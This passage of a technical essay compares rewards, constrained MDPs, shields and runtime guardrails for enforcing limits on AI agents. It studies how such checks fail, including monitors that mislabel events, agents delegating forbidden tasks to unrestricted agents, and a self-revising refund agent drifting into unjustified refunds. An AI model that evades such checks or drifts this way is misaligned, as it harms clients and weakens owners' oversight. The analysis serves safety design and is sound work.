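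Corollary 5 in the paper generalises this. A ConSat ranking has no equivalent reward unless the two rewards rank all policies in the same way, no policy gets above the threshold, or every policy reaches it. These exceptions should not reassure an owner much, because in each of them one of the two rewards alone determines the ranking.

A budget of exactly zero is a borderline case that matters because "expose nothing" sets one. The best possible cost then equals the threshold, so no policy can do better than the threshold and the second exception applies as written. But the argument from the table hardly changes. The two policies with a cost of 0.5 are still over the limit and still tied, so the reward must have zero weight. Always slow and always idle are both within the limit, and the owner prefers slow, so the reward must have nonzero weight. Therefore no reward is equivalent to a zero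 budget in the office example either.

### When one optimal policy is enough

All of this concerns whole rankings of policies. Making one chosen policy optimal is much easier, and Skalse and Abate call it "rather trivial" if the policy is deterministic and does not change over time. The agent can get a reward of 1 whenever it does what the chosen policy would do, and 0 otherwise. If the owner wants the assistant always to take the slow route, a reward of 1 for taking it and 0 for anything else is enough.

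This trick fails for the solution of the office example. Suppose a reward gives x points for the quick route and y for the slow one. The policy that takes the quick route 20 per cent of the time can be optimal only if x equals y, but then always taking the quick route is also optimal, at five times the permitted cost. Subtracting a fixed penalty per unit of cost fails for the same reason, since the penalty that makes the mixture optimal also makes the two routes equally good. In the geometric picture, the solution lies partway along an edge of the original triangle, and a linear objective that is highest there is equally high along the whole edge.

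The caveat is a problem for Su and colleagues because they define a policy as a function from states to actions, which makes it deterministic. The solution to any CMDP in their sense is therefore also optimal under some ordinary reward. So by their own definitions, "reward-only" MDPs are sufficient to produce the right final behaviour. The definition may be a mistake, because a few pages later they describe an agent sampling its actions from the policy. But their proposed architecture fits the definition, since it takes the single highest-scoring action at each step.

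Defenders of this view could argue, as Skalse and Abate do, that an agent still in training needs the right ranking of imperfect policies. Or they could argue that writing down the reward requires knowing which policy is best, which requires solving the constrained problem first. The second defence seems stronger for language-model agents because it applies even if nobody trains them on the reward. But it shifts the argument from what an MDP can express to the work of specifying the reward.

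### How often a reward fails

Abel and colleagues find no Markov reward for some tasks. In one, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, and any direction will do. Four policies are acceptable, but no reward based on the agent's position makes these four better than all the others.

Abel and colleagues consider two standards for capturing a set of acceptable policies. The stricter standard requires every acceptable policy to be optimal, while the looser one requires only that every acceptable policy score higher than every unacceptable one. The office limit alone meets the looser standard, even with randomised policies. If the assistant receives −1 for the quick route and 0 for anything else, every policy within the limit scores −0.2 or more, and every policy over it scores less. So one Markov reward can express the limit, and another can express the owner's wish for good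 reports. But no Markov reward on the same state and actions can express the combination, in which the limit comes first and the policies that meet it are ranked by the quality of their reports.

Abel and colleagues tested how common the failures are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. They drew 200 sets for each setting and used an algorithm to check whether a suitable reward existed for each set. In nearly every setting, some sets had none, and the share without one rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. This shows that the failures aren't confined to contrived examples. The results are weaker evidence about limits, because nobody chooses a privacy limit by drawing policies at random. Abel and colleagues also warn that the trends may be particular to their environments.

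Another experiment by Abel and colleagues gives more support to using rewards. An agent crosses a small grid to reach a flag and must avoid a square on fire, but 35 per cent of the time it slips sideways. The acceptable policies are very cautious. Next to the fire, the agent moves at a right angle to it and relies on slipping to make progress. With the usual reward of +1 for the flag and −1 for the fire, a standard learning algorithm learned slightly different policies. With a reward that their procedure had computed from the acceptable policies, it quickly learned one of those policies. A single reward can therefore produce strict caution if somebody already knows what cautious behaviour looks like in that environment.

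The best practical argument for giving limits a separate place may be that designing a suitable reward requires knowing the environment. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. A designer who moves the assistant from one office to another might therefore have to compute its reward again. With a CMDP, the designer can state the same limit in both offices, provided the cost function still counts the right thing, and leave the planner to work out what the limit requires in each.

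### What a set of limits can and cannot express

Several rewards with thresholds can separate some sets of policies that a single reward cannot. In *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, Miura (2023) takes the limits from a CMDP, ignores the objective, and asks which sets of policies the limits can separate from the rest. One test case is the environment with two states and two actions, where the acceptable policies take different actions in the two states. No single reward makes only these policies optimal, but two limits are enough to separate them. Suppose the agent gets one point each time it takes the second action, with a discount factor of 0.9. Its discounted total is 10 if it always takes that action and 0 if it never does. The acceptable policies score in between, so the limits "at least 2" and "at most 8" accept them and exclude the other two.

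Miura shows that some number of limits can separate the acceptable policies from the unacceptable ones exactly when no unacceptable policy has occupancies that are a weighted average of those of the acceptable policies. Deterministic policies are corners of the solid that contains all occupancies, and a corner is never an average of other points. So if every policy considered is deterministic, limits can always separate the two groups, unless an acceptable and an unacceptable policy have identical occupancies (for instance, because they differ only in a state that the agent never visits).

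This is more expressive than a single reward, but the guarantee may require as many limits as there are unacceptable policies. An environment with only four states and three actions already has 81 deterministic policies. Miura leaves an algorithm for finding the limits to future work.

Limits on averages also always allow mixtures of acceptable policies. In the two-state example, an agent that flips a fair coin at every step collects an average of 5 points and passes both limits, although it takes the same action in both states half the time. Suppose the office owner mainly wants the assistant to be predictable, and would accept always quick or always slow but not a coin flip between them. The coin flip is an average of the two acceptable policies, so no set of cost functions and budgets can exclude it while allowing both of them. Su and colleagues overlook demands of this kind when they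 call CMDPs "minimally sufficient". Several constraints they want, such as coherence between an agent's memory and its current goals, sound more like demands for consistency than bounds on a total.

Subramani and colleagues compare 17 ways of specifying objectives, including Markov rewards. They rank one above another if it can express every ordering of policies that the other can, in every environment with finitely many states and actions. One of the 17 is linear temporal logic, whose formulas use words such as "always", "eventually" and "until" and are either true or false of a whole run. An owner could use it to require that the assistant never delete a file until it has made a backup. Another is the reward machine, which tracks what stage a run has reached and changes the reward accordingly.

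Temporal logic, reward machines, long-run average rewards and two other candidates can each express some task that the other four cannot. A few formalisms can express everything that those ranked below them can, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that none of these few is practical to optimise in general. So the limited expressiveness of Markov rewards is not by itself an argument for CMDPs. A designer has to know what kind of limit they want before they can tell which extension will help. For example, "no more than 0.2 on average" suits a cost function, while "no deletion without a backup" suits temporal logic or a reward machine better.

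Skalse and Abate also identify a problem for systems that learn their reward from human judgements, a common method when people can recognise good behaviour but can't write a formula for it. Most such systems assume that a Markov reward exists and search for the one that fits best. If the people giving the judgements have a limit in mind, the system will still return a reward, but it will misrepresent what they want. How much harm this does is an open question, and Skalse and Abate suggest future work to bound the worst possible loss from such an approximation.

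### What the separate place costs

Randomising is often unwelcome in practice. Szepesvári notes that if chance decides what each customer sees on a website, people will ask who is accountable and how anyone can explain or reproduce the result. A client whose record leaked would probably not be satisfied to hear that their request was among the unlucky 20 per cent. This is a good reason to want deterministic policies, but requiring them makes the problem much harder.

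The linear program finds the best policy in reasonable time when policies can be randomised and the limits are on expected costs. McMahan (2025) reports in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that when policies must be deterministic, finding the best one is NP-hard even with one limit, and finding any feasible one is NP-hard with two or more. An NP-hard problem has no known method that is fast on every large instance, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Su and colleagues want deterministic policies and name many more than two constraints, so their version of the CMDP falls into the hard case.

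Szepesvári proves the difficulty using the classic hard problem of deciding whether a route through N towns, connected by one-way roads, can visit every town exactly once and return to the first. Each town becomes a state, each road out of it becomes an action, and the agent gets one point whenever it leaves the first town. A deterministic policy always leaves a town by the same road, so if it returns to the first town after k steps, it does so every k steps and its discounted total is 1/(1 − γᵏ). Two limits, one from above and one from below, require this total to be exactly 1/(1 − γᴺ), which only a route through all N towns achieves. With four towns and γ = ½, for example, the required total is 16/15, whereas a loop through only three towns gives 8/7. A fast method for finding feasible deterministic policies would therefore also solve the route problem quickly.

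Randomising does not always avoid the problem. The linear program uses a single discount factor, but an owner might want to discount money and not lost files. Eugene Feinberg showed in 2000 that checking feasibility is NP-hard again when there are enough limits that all have different discount factors. McMahan notes that checking feasibility is also hard for every common type of limit except a limit on expected cost, including limits that must hold in every run. The constrained problem is therefore easy mainly for limits on expected cost, the weakest kind, which single runs may exceed.

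These results concern exact solutions, and an approximate one may be good enough. McMahan gives an algorithm whose policy earns at least as much as the best feasible policy but may exceed each budget by a small margin that the owner chooses. The algorithm runs in reasonable time as long as the number of limits stays fixed. An owner who can't accept going over budget could lower each budget by the same margin beforehand and give up a little reward, if any policy can meet the lower budgets.

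A plan that is best under an expected limit can also stop looking best once it is under way. Moshe Haviv described this problem for constrained MDPs in 1996. Suppose one request in five is urgent, and a quick report is worth 20 points for an urgent request and 10 for any other. A slow report is worth 4 either way, and the cost and the limit are as before. The best plan is to take the quick route for every urgent request and for no others. This gives an average cost of 0.2 and an average reward of 7.2. But if the assistant solves the problem again each time a request arrives, with the same limit of 0.2, it will take the quick route only one time in five for urgent and ordinary requests alike, and the average reward will fall to 5.6.

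In an ordinary MDP, the rest of an optimal plan is also optimal, and most planning methods rely on this. McMahan restores the property by giving the agent an explicit allowance. At each step, the agent chooses an action and an allowance for every possible next state. The average of these allowances plus the amount the action uses immediately must not exceed the agent's current allowance. In the example, the assistant would set an allowance of 1 for urgent requests and 0 for the others, which averages to 0.2. When an urgent request arrives, the assistant has an allowance of 1, so it takes the quick route as planned.

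This construction also weakens the case for giving limits a separate place in the model. McMahan's enlarged problem is an ordinary MDP in which the allowance is part of the state, and the limit appears only in the list of actions available at each point. An MDP can therefore impose a limit on an average if the designer enlarges both the states and the actions. The theorems of Abel and colleagues and of Skalse and Abate do not rule this out, because they hold the states and actions fixed. The drawback is that the set of actions becomes enormous, and choosing the allowances for even one step is NP-hard, so McMahan's algorithm has to round them. McMahan presents the method for deterministic policies and states that it extends to randomised ones.

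All of these methods assume that the environment and the policy do not change. Su and colleagues admit that agents which revise themselves violate this assumption. They imagine a customer service agent that reviews its own work after each conversation. It notices that refunds end disputes quickly, and in time it gives them to nearly everyone. A CMDP could set a budget for the expected cost of unjustified refunds, and the original policy might well have stayed within it. But that budget applies to one policy, and this agent's policy changes slightly after every conversation. Someone would have to check each new policy against the limit, or stop the unjustified refunds in a way that does not depend on the policy.

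## The view that limits should be enforced outside the objective

A third view holds that every real prohibition should be enforced outside the objective, because no reward, however large, should make a breach worthwhile. A penalty allows a breach when the reward is large enough, and an expected budget lets some runs break the limit if others make up for it. The owner of the refund agent could instead put a check between the agent and the payment system that rejects any refund unless the order record shows a fault. The check would keep working however the agent revised itself.

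*SARC* holds that limits should be enforced outside the objective. It defines constraints as bounds that must hold "independently of reward maximization", and argues that no finite penalty can guarantee this in general. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot that may permanently damage its hardware by exceeding its torque limit once, even if its average torque is low. They note that learning agents struggle to respect limits that apply at every step, and that engineers often enforce such limits with an external safety filter.

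In theory, a constrained MDP with a budget of zero also forbids every violation. But an algorithm that learns by adjusting the weights on costs usually discovers a violation by committing it, whereas an external check can work from the first step of training. The check also works on an assistant that follows a prompt and has no stated reward.

### How a shield works

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, call such a component a shield. They compute it before the agent starts, from a rule about what must never happen and a rough model of how the environment can respond to each action. The calculation treats the environment as an opponent that may choose any response the model allows. It has four steps:

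1. Label the forbidden states.
2. Work backwards. Remove every state in which each available action could lead to a forbidden state or to one already removed, and repeat until nothing changes. The states that remain form the safe set.
3. In each safe state, block every action that could lead out of the safe set.
4. Let the agent choose among the remaining actions by reward.

Suppose the office assistant has to free space on a disk that holds a client's file. Once a clean-up starts, it will reach the file before a backup can finish, and the system may empty the bin at any moment.

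| State | Action | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Backed up | Clean up | The run ends with the backup intact |
| No backup | Back up | Backed up |
| No backup | Clean up | Clean-up running |
| Clean-up running | Back up | In the bin |
| In the bin | Restore | No backup, or Lost |
| Lost | None | The file is gone |

Only "Lost" is forbidden. The first round removes "In the bin", because the attempt to restore the file may come too late. The second round removes "Clean-up running", because its only action leads to "In the bin". "No backup" stays, since the assistant can always back the file up. The safe set therefore contains "Backed up" and "No backup", and within it the shield blocks only cleaning up without a backup.

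Suppose a clean-up earns 10 points, a backup loses 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. With the shield, the assistant backs up first and earns −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 points, instead of 10 for cleaning up immediately. It would still have to back up first if an immediate clean-up earned a million points, or if the system emptied the bin early only one time in a million. The shield's calculation uses only which outcomes are possible, not how likely they are.

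The check has to look more than one step ahead, because a one-step check would allow the clean-up, after which it would be too late to save the file. Alshiekh and colleagues compare this to a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge.

Their main worked example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. Water flows in at up to two litres a second, and the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. Opening the valve could add six litres before the controller can close it again, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres. The shield needs no information about the heater's energy use, which the agent learns to minimise by itself. But it must count the seconds since the valve last moved, so its state includes some history.

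The method works for any rule whose breach happens at a definite moment and can't be repaired afterward, such as "Never delete a file without a backup." "Reply to every client eventually" doesn't qualify, because there is always still time to reply. Neither does the office limit of 0.2 on average cost, because no single run can breach an average.

A shield can give the agent a list of allowed actions, or wait for the agent's choice and replace it if it is forbidden. If the shield replaces actions, the developer has to decide what the agent should learn from a blocked choice. An agent that receives the replacement's reward has no reason to stop proposing the forbidden action. Punishing the agent discourages such proposals, but Alshiekh and colleagues warn that forbidden actions may still be part of the final policy. In both cases, the shield has to stay on after training.

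### A ban fits the ordinary model

A shielded problem is an ordinary MDP. Alshiekh and colleagues construct it by combining the original state with the shield's state and removing the blocked actions. Any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges on this one, as long as the agent can see the shield's state.

Like Szepesvári, they let the available actions differ from state to state. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) does the same, and its definition of an MDP has no reward. A rule such as "no clean-up without a backup" therefore fits the model without modification.

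A Markov decision process has no way to derive the ban. Its transition probabilities show that a clean-up can end with the file lost, but nothing marks that outcome as forbidden, and maximising expected return does not involve computing a safe set. A designer could write the restricted action lists by hand, but would then have to foresee every action that might lead to harm several steps later. With a shield and a good enough model of the environment, the designer only has to recognise the harm itself.

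### Filters for language-model agents

An assistant that runs on a language model can produce an enormous number of different texts, and nobody has a complete table of their consequences. Most guardrails for such systems classify the text and refuse anything that looks unsafe. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, argue that a filter should judge outcomes instead, such as a user's bank balance falling below their monthly living costs. They measure the distance to failure with a margin ℓ(s), which is negative once the agent has failed. The value of a situation z is the smallest margin that the agent will ever have if it does its best to avoid failure:

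V(z) = max over policies of [min over times t of ℓ(sₜ)]

The safe set contains the situations where V(z) is zero or more. A monitor estimates whether a proposed action would take the system out of this set. If so, a fallback policy chooses a different action.

One simulation by Pandya and colleagues gives an agent a few chances to remove items from a shopping cart before checkout, when the total must be within $50. Suppose the cart contains items at $40, $35, $20 and $10, and the agent has two removals left. Removing the two most expensive items leaves $30. If the agent removes the $10 item first, the lowest total it can still reach is $55. The text "remove the $10 item" looks harmless, and the action lowers the total, but it guarantees that the agent will exceed the limit. Pandya and colleagues show an unfiltered Llama model making this kind of mistake.

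In its exact form, the filter resembles a shield with a measure of distance added. But Pandya and colleagues train a small language model to estimate the values in a simulator, which loses the guarantee. Their value equation also averages over possible next situations instead of using the worst one, so large margins in the likely cases can hide a rare failure. In a driving test, the trained monitor classified as safe 44 per cent of the actions that its own fallback failed to recover from.

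*MENTOR* (2026), a shield for agents that use software tools, is closer to the original game. It tracks tool calls and their results through the game, and the current position determines which calls are unsafe. It then changes the probabilities of the language model's next tokens (words or parts of words) so that the model cannot write an unsafe call. For example, if booking flights is forbidden but booking trains is allowed, the model can begin a tool name with "book", which both names share, but cannot continue with "flight".

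*SARC* is mainly about where the checks should go. It adds constraints to an agent's specification, alongside the states, actions and reward. Hard constraints block an action, soft constraints allow a breach for a stated penalty, and escalation constraints send the decision to a human. The specification must give each constraint's source, class and test, where the software applies the test, and what happens if the test detects a problem. The software can apply tests at a gate before an action, in a monitor during it, or in an audit afterwards, and a router passes cases to human operators.

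Hard constraints belong at the gate, or in the monitor if an action unfolds gradually, because an audit comes after the action and can only prevent the next one. *SARC* describes them as "architectural predicates", meaning yes-or-no tests in the software around the agent instead of terms in its reward. An instruction in the prompt is not enough, since the model may ignore or reinterpret it. A tool that rejects the call is harder to get around. The agent might also hand a forbidden task to another agent that isn't under the same ban, so *SARC* requires hard constraints to apply to every agent further down the chain.

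The gate checks only the current state and the proposed action. It can block a clean-up when there is no backup, but only if someone has already worked out that this combination is dangerous. *SARC* therefore provides a place to put the ban, but the people who write the specification have to derive it themselves, whereas shielding derives it for them.

*SARC* also says when states, actions and a reward are enough by themselves: the agent must be able to undo every action at no cost, no outside obligation can apply, and errors in either direction must be equally bad. An assistant that handles clients' files meets none of these conditions.

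### What a shield has to know

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it needs a model, since someone must know at least roughly which actions are unsafe and when. They argue that this is unavoidable if the allowed actions depend on the state. The model can be coarse, because it has to cover only what is relevant to the rule and include which outcomes are possible, without their probabilities. It therefore requires less information than computing an exact plan for a constrained MDP would.

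This reply works well for a water tank but less well for an assistant that can run any command on a computer. A model that treats every conceivable consequence as possible would block nearly everything, and one that omits a real consequence would give false assurance. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that building reliable simulators is still an open problem for many kinds of agent.

In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, if the environment does something that the model rules out, the game counts as won and the shield allows every action from then on. This makes sense in the proof, which doesn't cover environments outside the model. In an office, however, an unexpected event is a reason for more caution, and a designer would probably want the shield to stop and ask a human.

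The shield must also identify events correctly. *MENTOR* uses fixed rules to make decisions, but a second language model first translates tool calls and their results into events that the rules can use. If this model mislabels an event, the rules may allow a harmful call. *SARC* advises against runtime checks that need another language model, because they have the same unpredictability that they are supposed to limit. It prefers tests on things like amounts and identities. Such tests suit a cap on purchases, but it is hard to see how they could determine whether a paragraph reveals something confidential. *SARC* concedes that if a test misses a class of harmful actions, people can audit the system only "against the wrong specification".

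### Blocking useful work

A cautious detector will also stop harmless actions. *SARC* accepts this for hard constraints, arguing that a missed violation is worse. Qi and colleagues suggest rules that tighten only when the system is uncertain or suspects an attack. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with its model could turn that action into a breach, whatever the agent did next. Any unnecessary blocking therefore comes from a coarse model, and a more detailed one would reduce it.

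Another remedy is to send doubtful cases to a human, but people can review only a limited number. In one of *SARC*'s examples, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to ten minutes for a manager, and the system denies it if nobody answers. Suppose one manager needs ten minutes per order on average, and five orders arrive per hour. By *SARC*'s queueing formula, the average wait would be 50 minutes, and the system would deny many legitimate orders. With three orders per hour, the average wait would be ten minutes, still too long for many orders. The owner has to set the threshold and the number of managers together.

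Blocking unsafe actions also doesn't ensure that an agent completes its task. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) reports that even when enforcement intercepts up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, agents complete fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. This suggests that agents often fail to find a good alternative after a block, though it doesn't show that blocking caused the failures, since the agents might have failed anyway.

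### When no safe action is left

A shield always leaves the agent at least one action while the agent is inside the safe set. This guarantee no longer holds if a run starts outside the set or an unexpected event pushes the agent out of it. For example, if the assistant receives its task when the clean-up is already running, there is no safe action for the shield to allow.

Many systems refuse to act in such cases, but refusing also has consequences. Pandya and colleagues give the example of an agent that refuses to steer a car as it approaches an obstacle at high speed. *SARC* denies an action when no human responds in time. This is sensible for a purchase order, because not buying is usually harmless. The same rule would be a mistake for restoring a file from the bin, because the file could be lost while the agent waits for permission.

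A fallback policy is a better answer, but it has to take over while recovery is still possible. Pandya and colleagues found that a fallback helped little when paired with a monitor that detected only immediate failures, because the monitor often intervened too late. They therefore train the monitor and the fallback together.

*SiLR* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no gate with a graded one for agents that use tools, and tests it on electricity grids. It simulates the proposed action one step ahead and compares the violations on each branch of the grid separately, without adding them into one score. A graded gate can let an agent improve a situation that is already in violation, whereas a strict gate might reject every partial remedy. However, the graded rule is no longer an absolute prohibition, because it has to compare one violation with another.

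### When every action carries some risk

Heck and colleagues point out that a classical shield blocks any action that could later lead to a bad state, however small the probability. It would therefore block every e-mail that could reach the wrong person. Their generalised version allows only the least risky actions when zero risk is impossible. This might again leave the assistant idling forever, as under the "Safety First" preference.

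Most owners would rather cap the probability of harm. Allowing every action that adds only a little risk does not enforce such a cap, because small risks accumulate. If each of a hundred actions has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing a record, the chance of at least one exposure is about 63 per cent. Heck and colleagues show that shields which check only the increase in risk at each step cannot guarantee an overall limit.

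They also prove that for any limit strictly between zero and one, there are environments in which no shield can both guarantee the limit and allow every policy that meets it. Their proof needs only five states, and the office example illustrates the result. Suppose half of all requests concern client A and the other half client B. The quick route exposes a record 20 per cent of the time, the slow route never does, and the owner allows a 10 per cent chance of exposure per request.

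| Quick route for | Chance of exposure | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| A only | 10% | Yes |
| B only | 10% | Yes |
| Both | 20% | No |

When a request about A arrives and the assistant proposes the quick route, the shield has no information about what the assistant would have done for B. If it blocks the proposal, it may stop an assistant that uses the quick route only for A and so stays within the limit. If it allows the quick route for both clients, the chance of exposure can reach 20 per cent.

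Heck and colleagues describe two simple compromises. An optimistic shield calculates the risk as if the assistant would take the safest action in every case it does not observe. Here it allows the quick route for both clients, which can break the limit. A pessimistic shield calculates the risk as if the assistant would take the most dangerous action in those cases, and never allows the quick route. In their experiments, the pessimistic shields permitted the same actions as classical ones, and the optimistic shields blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions.

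A third option is to divide the permitted risk in advance, such as by allowing the quick route for A and never for B. This guarantees the limit without wasting any of the permitted risk. It resembles the allowances in McMahan's method. Heck and colleagues build such shields from logs of an agent's behaviour, adding one logged choice at a time and keeping it only if the worst case stays within the limit. The order matters, because a less useful choice added early can use up the risk that a better one would have needed. If B's reports are worth ten times as much as A's, a shield that processes A's requests first will allow the quick route for A instead of B. When the limit is zero, a shield can ignore the reward completely, because allowing one safe action never prevents it from allowing another. At any higher limit, someone has to decide which risky actions to allow, and that depends on how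 much each is worth.

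## Whether a penalty can do the work of a limit

Once a shield permits some risk, someone has to weigh the risk of each action against its benefit. With a penalty, the designer builds that comparison into the reward by subtracting points whenever something unwanted happens, and changes nothing else in the MDP. If a suitable penalty could always make the agent behave as a limit requires, the owner of the office assistant would need neither a constrained MDP nor a shield.

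### Added rewards that cancel out

Designers often add terms to a reward to speed up learning, such as points for partial progress. This is reward shaping, and in its strict form it cannot impose a limit at all. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described the strict form in 1999. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds this term to the reward for moving from s to s′:

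F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over a whole run, the discounted total of these terms is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Each potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. If the potentials are bounded, discounting shrinks the term left at the end of the run to zero. Only the potential of the starting state remains, and the agent cannot influence where a run starts. Every policy's expected return therefore shifts by the same amount, and the ranking of policies does not change.

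Suppose a designer tries to protect files by giving the state "file destroyed" a potential of −100 and every other state a potential of 0, with a discount factor of 0.99. Destroying a file then subtracts 99 points immediately. But each later step in that state adds 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 point, and the discounted total of those points is also 99. They cancel the deduction, so if it was worth destroying the file before, it still is.

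In *HARNESSMDP*, Yi and Song (2026) prove the same result for runs of fixed length without discounting, provided the final potential is zero. They train a controller that decides what a language-model agent should do next, such as retrieve, draft, check or revise. They also prove that a bonus for a particular action can change which policy is best, so a bonus for checking might produce an agent that checks needlessly. They therefore reward only the quality of the finished work.

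If the final potential can differ between runs, the sum no longer cancels completely. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) adds a running record of the constraint to the state, and adds the difference between successive potentials of that record to the reward. The intermediate terms cancel, but the last one depends on how far the record has drifted, so it can penalize a policy that keeps exceeding the limit. This requires a larger state and a potential that can grow without bound.

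Any other added term whose expected total differs between policies changes the objective. If the term is a deduction for harm, the agent will cause the harm whenever it gains more reward by doing so than the deduction takes away.

### Pricing the quick route

Suppose the designer subtracts p points per unit of cost. The quick route then scores 10 − p and the slow route still scores 4. An assistant that takes the quick route with probability q, and the slow route otherwise, has an expected score of 4 + (6 − p)q.

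| Penalty per unit of cost | Best behaviour | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6 | Always quick | 1 |
| Exactly 6 | Any mixture of quick and slow | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| Above 6 | Always slow | 0 |

So no penalty singles out the constrained solution, which takes the quick route 20 per cent of the time. The number 0.2 doesn't appear in the formula for the score, and an owner with a limit of 0.7 would arrive at the same penalty of 6.

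An owner can still use the 6 to judge how much reward is lost to the limit. Relaxing the limit from 0.2 to 0.3 would raise the best expected reward from 5.2 to 5.8, or 6 points per unit of relaxation.

Now suppose the quick report becomes worth 12 points. The break-even penalty rises to 8. An assistant with a penalty of 7 never took the quick route before, but now it always does, at five times the permitted cost. With an explicit limit, the assistant takes the quick route 20 per cent of the time both before and after the change, and its expected reward rises from 5.2 to 5.6.

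The jump from never to always occurs partly because there is only one kind of request. Suppose instead that the gain from the quick route varies between requests and is spread evenly between 0 and 10 points. A penalty of 8 then restricts the quick route to the fifth of requests where it gains the most, which meets the limit of 20 per cent without having to break ties at random. This is also the best policy within the limit. A fixed penalty can therefore work well when requests are varied and the designer knows how their gains are distributed. But the right penalty still depends on the rewards. If every gain rises by 2 points, a penalty of 8 allows the quick route for 40 per cent of requests, twice the limit.

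### The scalarization fallacy

In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári describes a general mistake behind attempts to replace a limit with a fixed price, which he calls the "scalarization fallacy". It begins with a correct observation about the Lagrangian, an expression that folds a limit into the objective:

L(π, λ) = expected reward + λ × (budget − expected cost), with λ ≥ 0

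We can treat this as a game in which the agent chooses the policy π to maximize L and an opponent chooses the penalty weight λ to minimize it. If the policy is within budget, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, and L equals the expected reward. If the policy is over budget, the opponent can raise λ without bound and drive L towards minus infinity. An agent that takes the opponent's reply into account therefore solves the constrained problem.

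Even a designer who knew the opponent's best penalty weight, λ*, could not guarantee a solution to the constrained problem by giving the agent the reward R − λ*C. With the weight fixed, the agent faces an ordinary MDP, so some deterministic policy is optimal even if every solution of the constrained problem has to randomise. The constrained solution is also optimal for this reward, but infinitely many other policies tie with it.

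Szepesvári compares this to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob always plays each move with probability one third, all of Alice's strategies have the same expected winnings. She still has a reason to randomise evenly, because Bob could exploit any other strategy if he were free to change his own. In the office example, the opponent would raise the penalty if the assistant took the quick route more than 20 per cent of the time and lower it if the assistant took the route less often. When the penalty is fixed, there is no opponent to adjust it, so the assistant has no reason to choose 20 per cent.

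### Limits that allow no harm at all

The case for penalties is strongest when the owner sets a budget of zero. In the office example, the solution is then always to take the slow route, and any penalty above 6 produces it. A penalty of 1,000 also works, and would still work if the quick report became worth 900 points.

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, prove a general result of this kind for controlling machines such as robots. Their conditions are:

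- The system is deterministic, so an action in a given state always has the same result.
- The reward has a fixed upper and lower bound.
- The system must never enter certain failure states, and a run that reaches one is over.
- Every run starts in the safe set.
- Once outside the safe set, the system fails within at most T steps, whatever the agent does.

There is then a finite penalty above which every optimal policy avoids failure and earns as much as any safe policy can. Raising the penalty further does no harm in theory.

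The proof compares the most an agent could hope for by leaving the safe set with the least it can expect by staying. The penalty p has to be large enough that

r_out + γ [R_out (1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) − γᵀp] < r_in + γV_min

On the left, r_out is the highest reward for an unsafe step, and R_out is the highest reward per step outside the safe set, which the agent might collect until it fails. On the right, r_in is the lowest reward for a step that stays safe, and V_min is the best safe policy's lowest return from any safe state. The penalty is discounted by γᵀ, so its required size grows exponentially with the delay.

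The same idea works for random outcomes in an MDP with finitely many states and actions, if some policy carries no risk of harm. Such an MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, so those that can cause harm have a smallest expected discounted amount of harm and a largest gain in reward over the best harmless policy. Any penalty greater than that gain divided by that amount makes all of them worse than the best harmless policy. The strongest readings of "cannot encode" are therefore false for a ban on harm in a known, finite environment, if all that matters is which policy is best.

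Even so, the penalty does not reproduce the owner's whole ranking. With a penalty of 1,000, an assistant that takes the quick route once in a thousand requests and the slow route otherwise has an expected score of about 3. That is higher than the score of an assistant that always idles, which the owner would prefer.

Massiani and colleagues reject using a penalty alone to enforce a limit above zero. In their example, only one penalty makes the best policy within the limit optimal, and under that penalty a policy that is certain to fail is also optimal.

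### How large is large enough

To deter harm that follows with probability P after k steps, the discounted expected penalty must exceed what the assistant gains from the action. The quick route gains 6 points over the slow one, so p must be greater than 6/(P × γᵏ). With a discount factor of 0.99:

| When harm follows the quick route | Probability of harm | Penalty must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 1 | 6 |
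| 500 steps later | 1 | About 913 |
| 1,000 steps later | 1 | About 139,000 |
| Immediately | 0.001 | 6,000 |
| 500 steps later | 0.001 | About 913,000 |

These figures assume that the designer knows the gain, the delay and the probability. A penalty guaranteed to work more generally has to be larger. Suppose an assistant could earn up to 10 points per step before a failure that comes at most 500 steps later, while idling safely earns nothing. The formula from Massiani and colleagues gives a penalty threshold of about 153,000, because the penalty has to outweigh everything the assistant might earn before the failure.

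Massiani and colleagues warn that choosing an enormous penalty to be safe can make the problem numerically unstable and lead to poor exploration, meaning that a learning agent tries too few actions to find a good policy. They expect the smallest sufficient penalty to work best, but say that designers often cannot compute it.

In principle, an explicit budget of zero can be set without these numbers, because any possibility of harm violates it. But a solver that has to estimate costs has similar trouble with late and rare harms. In the last row of the table, the harm adds only about 0.0000066 to the expected discounted cost, so a program that treats anything below 0.0001 as zero would miss it.

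*SARC* offers a counterexample to finite penalties that depends on rare harm. The agent can choose a safe action worth 0 or a risky one. The risky action earns G points with probability 1 − ε and violates a constraint with probability ε, which costs M points. It is the better choice whenever

(1 − ε)G − εM > 0, that is, when ε < G/(G + M).

For any finite M, the risky action is worthwhile if ε is small enough. With G = 10 and M = 1,000,000, for example, a risk below about 1 in 100,000 is small enough.

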